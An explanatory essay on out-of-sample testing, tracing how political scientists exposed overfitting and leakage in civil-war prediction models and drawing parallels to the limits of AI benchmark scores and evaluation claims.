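# Testing AI Evaluation Claims on Held-Out Data: What Political Science Shows and Where the Comparison Fails

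## Overfitting, held-out data and what a benchmark score claims

Out-of-sample testing means judging a predictive model on cases that were not used to build it. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to decide when a good result on known data justifies a claim about unknown cases. Political scientists faced this problem when statistical models of war that had seemed well supported failed to predict conflicts outside the data used to build them. AI developers face it whenever they publish a test score, because most readers want to know how the system will do on questions that were not in the test.

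### Why a good fit can mislead

A statistical model is a formula with adjustable numbers. A regression model of civil war, for instance, might multiply a country's income, population and share of mountainous land each by a weight, and combine the results into a risk of war. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that bring its predictions closest to the outcomes in a dataset. But every dataset mixes lasting regularities with accidents, such as recording errors and the luck of which cases were included. Adjusting a weight to match an accident can reduce the error on that dataset just as well as adjusting it to match a regularity. Overfitting means fitting these accidents, so that results look better on the data at hand than on new data.

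*Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (Yarkoni and Westfall, 2017) shows how large the effect of overfitting can be, using R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. With 200 people and five predictors, each correlated 0.4 with the outcome, R² averages 0.32 on the data used for fitting and 0.30 on new data. With 50 people and 20 predictors, each correlated only 0.1 with the outcome, it averages 0.45 on the fitted data and 0.02 on new data. Someone who saw only the results on the fitted data would choose the second model, which is nearly useless for prediction.

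"In-sample" here describes predictions of the same data that went into the fitting; "out-of-sample" describes predictions of any other data. The political scientists Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, define generalisation error as a model's prediction error across the whole population of interest, beyond the sample behind it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what test scores can support, put the same distinction in symbols. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases, each with inputs $x_i$ and a true outcome $y_i$, the empirical error is

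$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a miss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

the average penalty over every case the population could supply. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ directly, because most of those cases are unseen. The empirical error on held-out data estimates it, much as a poll estimates an election result.

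### Splitting the data

Researchers usually get held-out data by dividing one dataset at random before doing anything else. They fit the model's weights on the training set, then use a validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as one with five predictors and one with twenty. They use the test set only at the end, when they run the chosen version on it and report the error. Cranmer and Desmarais say the test set is typically 30 to 50 per cent of the data.

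Teams use a separate validation set because choosing between versions of a model is a kind of fitting. If a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on some set of cases, that version's lead is probably partly luck, and its score on those cases will overstate its performance. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, warn that using one procedure both to tune a model and to estimate its error can badly misstate performance. An untouched test set removes the problem. Yarkoni and Westfall point out that it also lets researchers experiment as much as they like beforehand, since any overfitting will show up as a disappointing final result.

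Holding data back leaves fewer cases for fitting, which makes the model less stable. When cases are scarce, as with civil wars, researchers often use k-fold cross-validation, which lets every case serve for both fitting and testing, though never in the same round. They randomly divide the data into $k$ parts, or folds, usually between three and ten. They fit the model on all but one fold, predict the outcomes in the remaining fold and record the error. They repeat this until they have predicted each fold once, then average the errors.

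Take six invented countries, with their populations and the number of armed clashes in a year, and two rules for predicting clashes. One rule copies the figure of the country closest in population. The other predicts the average of all the countries in the training data. With three folds of two countries each, the results are:

| Country | Population (millions) | Clashes | Fold | Closest-country prediction (error) | Average prediction (error) |
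|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 (4) | 6.25 (2.25) |
| B | 14 | 8 | 2 | 4 (4) | 4.75 (3.25) |
| C | 20 | 3 | 3 | 8 (5) | 7 (4) |
| D | 27 | 7 | 1 | 5 (2) | 6.25 (0.75) |
| E | 33 | 5 | 3 | 7 (2) | 7 (2) |
| F | 41 | 9 | 2 | 5 (4) | 4.75 (4.25) |
| Mean error | | | | 3.5 | 2.75 |

For example, the rules may use only B, C, E and F to predict country A, because D is in the same fold as A. B is the closest of the four, with 8 clashes, and the four average 6.25 clashes.

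The closest-country rule has zero error in-sample because each country is its own closest match, while the average rule misses by 2 clashes. Under cross-validation, the average rule has the smaller error. Six cases are far too few to support a conclusion, but the calculation works the same way for six thousand.

The method works only if every step of building the model happens inside the training folds. Yarkoni and Westfall give a harmless-looking example of breaking this condition, in which a researcher rescales a column of figures using the whole dataset before splitting it. The training rows then carry some information about the test rows. This is leakage, which is any route by which information about the test reaches the model.

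### From regressions to AI benchmarks

In machine learning, the held-out test became a public contest. By the late 1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had seen AI researchers promise a great deal and deliver little. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Researchers received a concrete problem and public training data, and their models were scored on data the researchers had not seen. Modern benchmarks descend from this framework. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Most benchmarks also come with a public ranking of models.

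These tests now evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes as layers of connected nodes whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training. Fitting a network works on the same principle as fitting a regression, but with billions of weights instead of a handful. In pre-training, developers adjust a language model's weights so that it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, work through problems and decline certain requests. According to the same assessment, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

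DARPA's contests supplied the training data along with the test, so everyone knew what the models had been able to learn from. A benchmark for a general-purpose model is often only a test, with the training done elsewhere. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that whoever runs the test can't control what went into the model's training and has no sure way of finding out.

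A capability benchmark measures how well a system performs some kind of task. MMLU, for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. A safety benchmark measures a system's potential to cause harm, for example by counting how often it complies with dangerous requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, argues that the two involve different kinds of judgement. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, but one may judge it less safe because it could help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not produce. The review also cautions that safety benchmark scores record resistance to specific prompts, which people then describe as safety in general.

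### An overfitted model and an overfitted claim

A benchmark score can mislead because the model has fitted the test questions. The questions and their answers may have been on web pages in the pre-training data, or post-training may have trained the model on near copies. The score is then accurate for those questions but overstates how well the model would do on others of the same kind.

A result can also mislead when the model has had no exposure to the test questions. Every evaluation report contains an evaluation claim, an inference from a score to a system's performance or behaviour beyond the test. Its writers choose the benchmark, the wording of the prompts, the scoring rule and the systems for comparison. Given enough choices, some combination will favour almost any conclusion. Yarkoni and Westfall call this procedural overfitting. They apply the term to researchers who try several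 analyses and report the one that "worked", which fits chance patterns in the data just as a flexible formula does. They cite a demonstration by Simmons and colleagues in which moderate freedom of this kind raised the false positive rate above 60 per cent.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, compares how well models recognise harmless behaviour as harmless with how safely they respond to harmful tasks. Across seven models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.64, which suggested that models good at one tended to be bad at the other. Across eighteen models, it was +0.02. The apparent trade-off came from the small sample of models, and a report that stopped at seven would have presented it as a finding about AI systems. This error can occur even if no model has seen the questions in advance.

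How models rank can depend on the choice of benchmark. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often did not, and some correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore report that its model is less biased than a competitor's even though another bias benchmark would rank them the other way round. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about ambiguous social situations, is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, but BBQ rankings correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A concept like bias may have several parts on which models rank differently, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.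 But if bias does have several such parts, a result on one benchmark is weaker support for a claim about bias as a whole.

New questions of the same type would catch a model that had fitted the old ones. They would do little for a claim about bias that depends on having picked BBQ. The roles in a civil-war study and an AI evaluation line up roughly as follows:

| | Civil-war regression | AI evaluation report |
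|---|---|---|
| Model | An equation with a few weights, each attached to a named factor | A neural network with billions of weights |
| Data for fitting | Country-years, with a record of whether war began | Web text and post-training examples, often undisclosed |
| Data for testing | Country-years the researcher set aside, if any | Benchmark questions, often public |
| Researcher | Usually one team, which fits the model and interprets it | A developer trains the model; the developer or an outside evaluator chooses and runs the tests |
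| Claim | These factors help to account for where civil wars begin | The system can do this kind of task, or will behave safely, outside the test |

The comparison is weakest in the row for the researcher. A political scientist who suspects overfitting can check by refitting the equation on fewer cases. An outside evaluator usually cannot retrain the AI model and may not know what data it was trained on.

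### What a random split assumes

A random split supports a claim about new cases if the test cases come from the same population as the training cases and did not influence any part of the fitting, including the choice between versions of the model. Cranmer and Desmarais explain that random splitting is powerful because the two sets can be expected to share only the process that generated them. A model that has fitted chance patterns in the training set therefore gains nothing from them on the test set.

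A random split of conflict records from 1945 to 1999 tests predictions only for other cases from the same period. If the causes of war changed afterwards, the test would not reveal it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka state the conditions for a benchmark more formally. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to check. If a model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 74 to 86 per cent. Independence from the model can be relaxed somewhat, because certain kinds of test-set reuse still allow a valid inference with wider error margins or more test cases. Nobody can directly test the assumption that the data are draws from one distribution. Benchmark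 questions are seldom drawn at random. People write them or collect what is available, so the population they represent depends on what a reader counts as similar.

How much this matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's summary, *New Report* (2026), some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. The results may then be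 good evidence that model A beat model B on the test, but not that model A is better at that kind of question.

Most evaluation claims extend beyond questions similar to those in the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka order these claims by how much they assume. Extending a score to other benchmarks requires evidence that performance holds up when the questions and the scoring change. Extending it to a task in general, such as mathematical reasoning, requires an argument that the benchmark captures what matters about the task. Using it to make a decision, such as whether to release a system, requires considering the consequences of being wrong and who would bear them. A random split provides none of this, even when both of its assumptions hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably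 predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

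## Why political scientists asked for tests on unseen data

Research on war also had a gap between published results and performance on new cases. By 2000, political scientists had records covering most countries over several decades, and they used regressions to find conditions associated with war. They usually accepted a finding if it was statistically significant, and few checked whether their models could distinguish countries where war was about to begin from the others.

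### Two influential models of civil war

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, made this check on two of the best-known models in the field. James Fearon and David Laitin had published one in 2003, and Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler the other in 2004. Each is a logistic regression, or logit, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)}}$$

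The $x$'s are the factors, the $\beta$'s are the weights, and $p$ is the probability that a civil war begins.

Fearon and Laitin's model estimates the probability that a civil war will start in each country in each year. Its eleven factors include income per head, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports, recent political instability, democracy, and ethnic and religious diversity. Collier and Hoeffler's model uses five-year periods, and its factors include dependence on commodity exports, male secondary schooling, economic growth and the time since the last war. *Prediction and cross validation* (Kindel 2016), a set of slides that reruns part of the analysis, lists the World Bank and the US House of Representatives among the models' users.

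Those users mostly wanted to know which factors matter, and the models provided a p-value for each factor. A factor's p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the one in the data if the factor had no real association with war. Researchers conventionally call a factor significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

A statistically significant factor can still be almost useless for predicting where war will begin. Suppose that half of 6,300 country-years have some feature, and that 65 wars begin in that half and 42 in the other. The feature is significant, with a p-value of about 0.025. But it raises the yearly risk of war only from 1.3 to 2.1 per cent, and anyone who used it as a warning would raise 3,150 alarms to catch 65 wars. Ten times as much data with the same proportions would make the p-value tiny without making the warning any more accurate.

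Ward and colleagues argue that conflict research had focused on statistical significance and neglected prediction, and so had a distorted view of what matters most. They concede that researchers may not intend such models for prediction, but they object when someone bases a policy on the significant factors without asking how well the whole model predicts.

### Looking for wars the models had already seen

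The easier of their two tests was in-sample. They took the probabilities that each model gave for its own data and counted an alarm wherever the probability passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Fearon and Laitin's model identified none of the 107 onsets (beginnings of civil wars) in its data. Collier and Hoeffler's did slightly better:

| Collier and Hoeffler's model, threshold 0.5 | War began | No war began |
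|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 5 |
| No alarm | 43 | all other periods |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 3 of 8, or 37.5 per cent. Recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 3 of 46, or 6.5 per cent.

This failure doesn't show up in a model's accuracy, the share of all cases it classifies correctly. Fearon and Laitin's model is about 98 per cent accurate because war begins in fewer than two of every hundred country-years. A rule that always predicts no war is at least as accurate. The rule is more accurate than Collier and Hoeffler's model, which correctly predicts three wars but wrongly predicts war in five peaceful periods, and so makes two more errors than the rule.

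Overfitting cannot be the explanation here, because the two models did poorly on the very wars that had shaped their weights.

The 0.5 threshold is harsh, though. When an event is this rare, a model could give every country exactly the right probability and still never reach 0.5. The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a war is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any probability above 0.1, the point where the expected harm from ignoring the risk ($0.1 \times 9$) equals the expected harm from a needless alarm ($0.9 \times 1$). A model that finds no wars at 0.5 therefore cannot single out individual wars with confidence, but it may still put countries in roughly the right order of risk.

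### Ranking countries by risk

To judge the ranking, researchers vary the threshold from high to low. At each setting they plot recall against the false positive rate, the share of peaceful cases that raise an alarm. The result is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen onset gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peaceful case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

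Ward and colleagues used this kind of measure in their harder, out-of-sample test, in which they cross-validated both models. Kindel's rerun with four folds gives an average area of 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's model and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's. Repeating the random division into folds 200 times changed these figures by only a few hundredths.

So both models predict cases outside the fitting data better than chance. Given one country-year in which war began and one in which it didn't, Fearon and Laitin's model assigns the higher risk to the first about three times in four. That accuracy is respectable for a claim about which countries are prone to civil war, but far too low to predict where the next one will start.

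Researchers can use the same measure to see what a single factor adds, by refitting the model without that factor and checking how far the area falls. Ward and colleagues compared each variable's statistical significance with its predictive power and found that significance was a misleading guide. Some variables that readers had taken to be important causes did little to separate wars from peace. They conclude that unless out-of-sample tests become routine, the field will struggle to get beyond the broad statement that income and population matter most.

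### Why rare events need precision

ROC curves can make a model of rare events look better than it is. Suppose there are 100 war onsets in 10,000 country-years, and a model catches 80 of them while raising false alarms in 5 per cent of the peaceful cases. On a ROC curve this looks excellent. But 5 per cent of 9,900 is 495 false alarms, so only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, a precision of 14 per cent. If half of the 10,000 cases had been onsets, the same two rates would have given a precision of 94 per cent. The ROC curve would be identical, because neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on how common war is.

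Cranmer and Desmarais therefore recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Neither measure includes correct predictions of peace, so a model gets no credit for the easy cases. They note that fewer than a thousand of the more than one million possible wars between pairs of states since 1816 took place. Random guessing gives an area under the curve roughly equal to the share of events, about 0.01 in the example above.

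They overstate the case when they write that a model that never predicts war would do well by the ROC criterion. Such a model would do well on accuracy, but since it gives every case the same risk, its area under the ROC curve is 0.5, the same as guessing. Their recommendation still holds, because the problem is models that rank cases fairly well but produce far more false alarms than correct predictions of war.

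A later test of Fearon and Laitin's model shows this happening. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, took the model's probabilities for 1999, the last year in its data, and carried them forward to the 33 onsets of 2000–2009. They let each country's risk accumulate until a war began. With a yearly risk of $p$, the chance of at least one onset within $t$ years is $1-(1-p)^t$. Nigeria's yearly risk of about 15 per cent had grown to 54 per cent by 2004, when a war did begin, and after a reset it had reached 54 per cent again by the next onset in 2009. The counts below are from the tables in the article's 2012 draft, and precision and recall follow from them:

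| Threshold | Onsets found (of 33) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 26 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 256 | 6% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 21 | 508 | 4% | 64% |

The two war onsets found at a threshold of 0.5 were both in Nigeria. When the threshold is low enough to catch nearly half of the wars, about 19 in 20 alarms are false.

Some of this comes from how the test accumulates risk. Nigeria's 54 per cent was the chance of a war at some point in five years, but the table treats it as a forecast for 2004 alone. Ward and colleagues also say that the model vastly over-predicts, because its probabilities for the decade add up to 81 onsets. But that sum counts the same risk again every year. In 2000, before any risk had accumulated, the probabilities added up to about 2 onsets, and ten years at that rate would give about 20, which is too few.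 The model's weakness at identifying the right countries and years is harder to explain away. Its area under the ROC curve for the whole decade was 0.65, compared with 0.74 in Kindel's cross-validation.

### An earlier test on wars between states

The argument for held-out tests was already ten years old when researchers began to scrutinize the civil-war models. Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, complained that findings about wars between states varied from article to article with small changes in method. They knew of no legitimate statistical model of annual data that had given a probability above 0.5 to a conflict that occurred.

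They suspected that the standard models were averaging over very different situations. If Swaziland or St Lucia became slightly less democratic, the chance of war between them would stay close to zero. If Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, it might drop sharply. A logit largely misses this difference because it gives each factor one weight for all pairs of countries. Radean and Beger (2025) share this worry about averages in *Not so average after all* and advise researchers to report a factor's estimated effect for every case in the data.

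Beck and colleagues replaced the logit with a small neural network. Writing $\Lambda$ for the logistic function above, their model is

$$p = \Lambda\Big(\gamma_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \gamma_j\, \Lambda(X\beta_{(j)})\Big)$$

where $X$ holds the factors for one pair of countries in one year. In place of a single logistic curve it combines $M$ of them, each with its own weights, so the effect of democracy can depend on everything else about the pair. They settled on about 25 curves. With seven factors, that makes 226 adjustable numbers, where the logit has eight. They used a statistical penalty that favours small weights, but a model this flexible could still fit a great many accidents.

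This is why the held-out test mattered so much to them. Their data had 23,529 yearly observations of pairs of countries, mostly neighbours or pairs that included a major power. A new militarised dispute began in 4.1 per cent of these observations. They fitted both models to the data from 1947–85 and chose the number of curves using random splits of that data. They looked at the data from 1986–89 only once, after making these choices.

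Those four years contained 84 disputes and 2,398 peaceful cases. The logit predicted no disputes. The neural network correctly predicted 14 and raised 14 false alarms, giving it a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 16.7 per cent. Both models were right in 2,398 of 2,482 cases, because the network's false alarms offset its hits, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

The network found 25.3 per cent of disputes in the years used for fitting, but only 16.7 per cent in the test period. Beck and colleagues attributed the fall to either slight overfitting or a change in the world after 1985, and a single test period can't show which. They were more confident that the network had found some structure in international politics that stays fairly stable over time, arguing that a model could not forecast later disputes without it. Even researchers with no interest in forecasting should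 therefore care about the result, because a theory of what causes war also implies something about future wars.

de Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski (2004), in *Untangling Neural Nets*, objected that the network had beaten a weak opponent. They fitted a more complete logit and found that the network did not do substantially better. Since a logit makes it easier to test hypotheses about particular factors, they preferred to keep it. They also disputed the standards that Beck and colleagues had used to judge forecasts.

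Beck, King and Zeng (2004), in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict*, replied that the network still forecast substantially better on the same data. They calculated that it improved on the new logit by as much as that logit improved on a model with no theoretical variables. They added that their critics had assumed the form of democracy's effect on war in their formula, although that form was the point in dispute.

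Both sides accepted out-of-sample forecasting as one of the standards for judging such work, but they still could not agree on which model had performed better. Testing on held-out years constrained how each model was fitted. It did not determine which logit to use for comparison or how to score the forecasts, and the two sides mostly disagreed about those choices. A developer makes the same two choices when it reports that its AI system outperforms a competitor's.

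### From no validation to pure prediction

Cranmer and Desmarais place studies like these on a continuum according to how much they rely on prediction. At one end, a researcher only fits a model and interprets the weights. In-sample checks come next, such as R² or a ROC curve drawn on the data used to fit the model. The 0.5-threshold counts for the two civil-war models are also in-sample checks.

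Cranmer and Desmarais see an important boundary beyond this, where researchers start to test out-of-sample. The model still comes from a theory, and researchers check it against held-out data. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke's cross-validation and the 1986–89 test are both of this kind. Another boundary lies near the far end, where researchers stop deriving the model from a theory and search for whatever predicts best. Machine learning researchers and the developers of large AI models work this way.

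They say most political science stays near the starting point. In May 2016 they searched political science journals published since 2005 and found 283 results for "cross validation" or "out of sample", against 3,151 for "logistic regression" or "logit". The count is crude, since an article can mention cross-validation without using it, but this is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

Cranmer and Desmarais want researchers to move along the continuum without giving up theory. A misspecified model, one with the wrong factors or the wrong form, can still fit the data used to build it if it has enough adjustable weights. Testing it on held-out data exposes its faults. Held-out data also let researchers compare theories whose factors are too entangled to separate in one regression. Cranmer and Desmarais require a sensible baseline for these tests and fresh test data for later studies.

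When even the best theory predicts badly, political scientists see two possible reasons. Researchers may have missed the main causes, or the outcome may be too noisy or too badly measured for anyone to predict well. A poor score does not show which is true.

### The dispute over explanation and prediction

Writing in the *New York Times* in 2012, the political scientist Jacqueline Stevens cited an article by Fearon and Laitin as evidence that political scientists are bad forecasters. Ward and colleagues called the charge wildly off the mark because the article does not deal with forecasting at all. Fearon left that dispute to others and restated the article's argument in *Grievances and civil war* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. He and Laitin had asked what distinguishes countries that tend to have civil wars from those that don't. They answered that aggrieved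 groups exist almost everywhere, so differences in the opportunity to mount an insurgency explain more of the variation than grievances do.

This defence partly answers the criticism based on the 0.5 threshold, since a claim about which countries are prone to war does not imply that anyone can predict the year it will start. It is weaker against a ranking test, which checks something close to what Fearon and Laitin claimed. In their 2013 article, Ward and colleagues also point out that the original paper presents its main findings as predicted probabilities, in a figure showing how the five-year risk of war varies with income and ethnic make-up. They doubt that researchers can claim to have explained civil war when their statistically significant variables help so little in identifying where it breaks out.

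The defence is even weaker when researchers give policy advice. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that anyone who says a policy will have a certain consequence is making a prediction, whatever their model was built for. He accepts that predicting politics is hard, but thinks failed predictions are still just as relevant. He asks why we should be so confident that a theory is correct if it is a poor guide to future events. A developer who makes an evaluation claim about an AI system cannot use the defence at all, because the claim is already about performance on new cases.

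A more serious difficulty is that a real cause may add little to prediction. Fearon argues that governments partly choose how badly they treat a group, and can treat it worse when it has little capacity to rebel. He mentions the Roma, whom many countries abuse terribly with little risk of rebellion. Grievances could therefore cause war and still be only weakly associated with it across countries. A variable can also help to predict an outcome without causing it. If cities with more crime hire more police, for example, police numbers will help to predict crime.

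In *Prediction, history and political science*, the philosopher Robert Northcott illustrates the general problem with Coulomb's law, which gives the electrical force between charged particles. Outside the laboratory, the law may predict a particle's path badly because other forces also act on the particle, but it still describes the electrical force correctly. Physicists can trust the law there because it predicts accurately in experiments that shut out other forces, and because the electrical force works the same way in both places.

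Political scientists rarely have such an experiment. Nobody can change a country's economic growth, hold everything else constant and watch the next election. Northcott adds that causes in politics tend to be fragile, so a relationship found in one setting often fails in another. A theorist who says that a factor has a real effect but other factors mask it may be right, but usually can't point to any setting where that factor alone has predicted well.

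Northcott does not conclude that everyone should take up forecasting, because predicting an outcome correctly does not reveal its causes. He reserves the term "scientific prediction" for predictions that test a particular theory, often by varying one factor while controlling for the rest. He values predictions made in advance because they reduce the number of competing explanations. Far fewer theories can predict five elections beforehand than can explain all five afterwards. Where predicting in advance is too difficult, he recommends detailed historical work on single cases, such as interviewing voters after an election to find out why a candidate won. Ward and colleagues, by contrast, hope for general models that remain accurate on new data.

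The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a different problem, which is that a predictive score can barely register an improvement that matters. In *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance to choose among models* (2015), he describes fitting models of opinion polls and finding that clear improvements hardly changed the cross-validated error. His explanation uses log loss, a common penalty for forecasts given as probabilities. If the true share of people who hold some opinion is $q$ and a model says $\hat{q}$, the average penalty per person is

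$$-\big[q \log \hat{q} + (1-q)\log(1-\hat{q})\big]$$

If the true share is 0.40, a model that predicts 0.41 has a penalty of 0.6732, compared with 0.6730 for a perfect model. Models that predict 0.38 and 0.44 have penalties about 0.0006 and 0.003 higher than the model that predicts 0.41. The differences between 38, 41 and 44 per cent matter politically in an election, but they change the score so little that detecting them would require a huge number of cases.

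Almost all of the penalty comes from uncertainty about how any one person will answer, which no model of group shares can remove. In reply to a reader, Gelman suggests comparing predictions for whole states instead of individual voters. This is still an out-of-sample test, but at the level the model is meant to describe. Gleditsch makes the related point that, for policy, knowing how a particular input changes a prediction can be more useful than finding the model with the best overall fit.

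Small differences are hard to interpret for rare events as well. Gleditsch reports that he and two colleagues fitted models of civil war to data from 1960–1999 and used them to predict onsets in 2000–2009. A model that included inequality between ethnic groups identified 8 of 26 onsets, while one based on inequality between individuals identified 4. He calls this far from perfect foresight but not a negligible difference. But these counts leave out false alarms, and 26 onsets is a small sample. Suppose the better model identified the same four onsets as the other, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the same model identified all four extra onsets.

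## How held-out tests went wrong in civil-war research

A held-out test guards against overfitting only if the test data are not used in any step of building the model. In the late 2010s, several conflict researchers reported excellent predictions of civil war on data that their models had supposedly never used. Other researchers read the code and found that information about the test cases had reached the models. In one case, the published code contained no out-of-sample test.

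### A claim that random forests could predict civil war

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data*, tried to improve on the logits with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income per head is below some level, until the cases in each group mostly share an outcome. Each tree in the forest uses a random sample of the cases and draws its questions from random subsets of the factors. The forest's probability of war is the share of trees that predict war. Because a tree can apply different questions to rich and poor countries, a forest can capture effects that vary from place to place, as Beck and colleagues had wanted from their neural network. It can also memorise its training data almost perfectly.

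The data covered 7,140 country-years from 1945 to 2000, with 116 onsets and 90 variables. The forest's area under the ROC curve was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for Fearon and Laitin's logit, 0.82 for Collier and Hoeffler's, and 0.80 for a third by Håvard Hegre and Nicholas Sambanis. Wang (2018), in a comment published under the same title, called the improvement dramatic.

The team also reported a test on later data, 737 country-years from Africa and the Middle East between 2001 and 2014. They wrote that the forest correctly predicted nine of the twenty onsets and the logits none. Other researchers, including Cranmer and Desmarais, soon cited the article.

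### What the published code did

The journal's editor, Gill (2018), reports in *Adventures in Replication* that two critiques arrived independently in 2017, one by Wang and the other by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg. Both relied on the code and data that the team had posted with the article.

Wang showed that one error was visible in a figure. The article gave the area under the random forest's ROC curve as 0.91, but the plotted curve clearly enclosed more than that. Its true area was 0.97. The team had used cross-validation to choose the forest's settings, but then fitted the forest to the whole dataset and drew the curve from its predictions for the same cases. When Wang redrew the figures with cross-validation, the forest missed a substantial number of wars.

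Neunhoeffer and Sternberg trace this kind of mistake to a software default. Unless the researcher supplies new data, the prediction command returns predictions for the training data. They believed the 0.91 also arose this way. But Wang reproduced 0.91 by cross-validation and got 0.97 only from the forest trained on the full data, which accounts for both numbers.

The test on the years 2001–2014 was also faulty, because it used predictions for the wrong years. The posted file for 2001–2014 had only eight predictors, under names that did not match the training data, so nobody could have run the forest on it. The code instead drew 737 of the forest's predictions for 1945–2000 at random and compared them with the 737 outcomes from the later period. A country's outcome in 2005 might therefore have been compared with the probability predicted for a different country in 1962.

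Random numbers can still appear to predict wars. The code had built each tree from 90 war onsets and only 30 peaceful country-years, so that peaceful cases would not dominate. A forest built this way gives almost every case a high probability of war. In Wang's cross-validated version, the average predicted risk was 33.6 per cent, although war had begun in only 1.6 per cent of cases. Many random draws from such predictions will pass a threshold of 0.5, including some that are matched to real wars, but about the same share of peaceful years will pass it too.

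### Choosing a model and estimating its error

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg used a simulation to show how far such mistakes can distort a result. They generated 2,000 cases, gave each a 5 per cent chance of being an event, and added 90 predictors that were random noise. No model can predict these events, so any apparent success must come from the method of testing. The correct area under the ROC curve is 0.5, and the correct area under the precision-recall curve is 0.05.

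They put 1,500 cases in a training set and 500 in a test set, then estimated a random forest's performance in six ways. Some used down-sampling, which discards most of the non-events so that the two outcomes are equally common.

| Procedure | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitted an untuned forest to the training set and scored it on the test set | Close to the truth |
| 2 | Ran ten-fold cross-validation on the training set, without tuning | Close to the truth |
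| 3 | Split the training set into folds, then down-sampled only the folds used for fitting | Close to the truth |
| 4 | Down-sampled the training set first, then split it into folds | Too high |
| 5 | Tuned a down-sampled forest by cross-validation, then scored the best version on the training set | Far too high |
| 6 | Took the forest from procedure 5 and scored it on the test set | Close to the truth |

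Procedure 4 fails because half the cases in each test fold are events, compared with only one in twenty in the full data. Guessing therefore gives an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5 instead of 0.05. Procedure 5 fails because the final score comes from cases the forest has memorised. Procedures 5 and 6 use the same forest, so the tuning did no harm as long as the final score came from untouched data.

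Reporting the winning version's own cross-validated score would be a milder error than procedure 5, but not a trivial one. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true area under the ROC curve of 0.80, and their estimates have independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.86. In practice the overstatement is smaller, because estimates made on the same folds tend to be too high or too low together.

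Nested cross-validation avoids this bias. For each test fold, the researcher runs a second cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the settings, fits the model with those settings to the same data, and then scores it on the test fold. Wang reports nested results in an appendix for this reason.

### From 0.43 to 0.07

To test the forest properly, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg split the team's main dataset by date. They used 1945–1989, with 88 onsets in 5,299 country-years, for training and 1990–2000, with 28 onsets in 1,841 country-years, for testing. They then repeated the six procedures. Procedure 5, which they took to be the team's own, gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.43. The same forest scored 0.07 on the later years.

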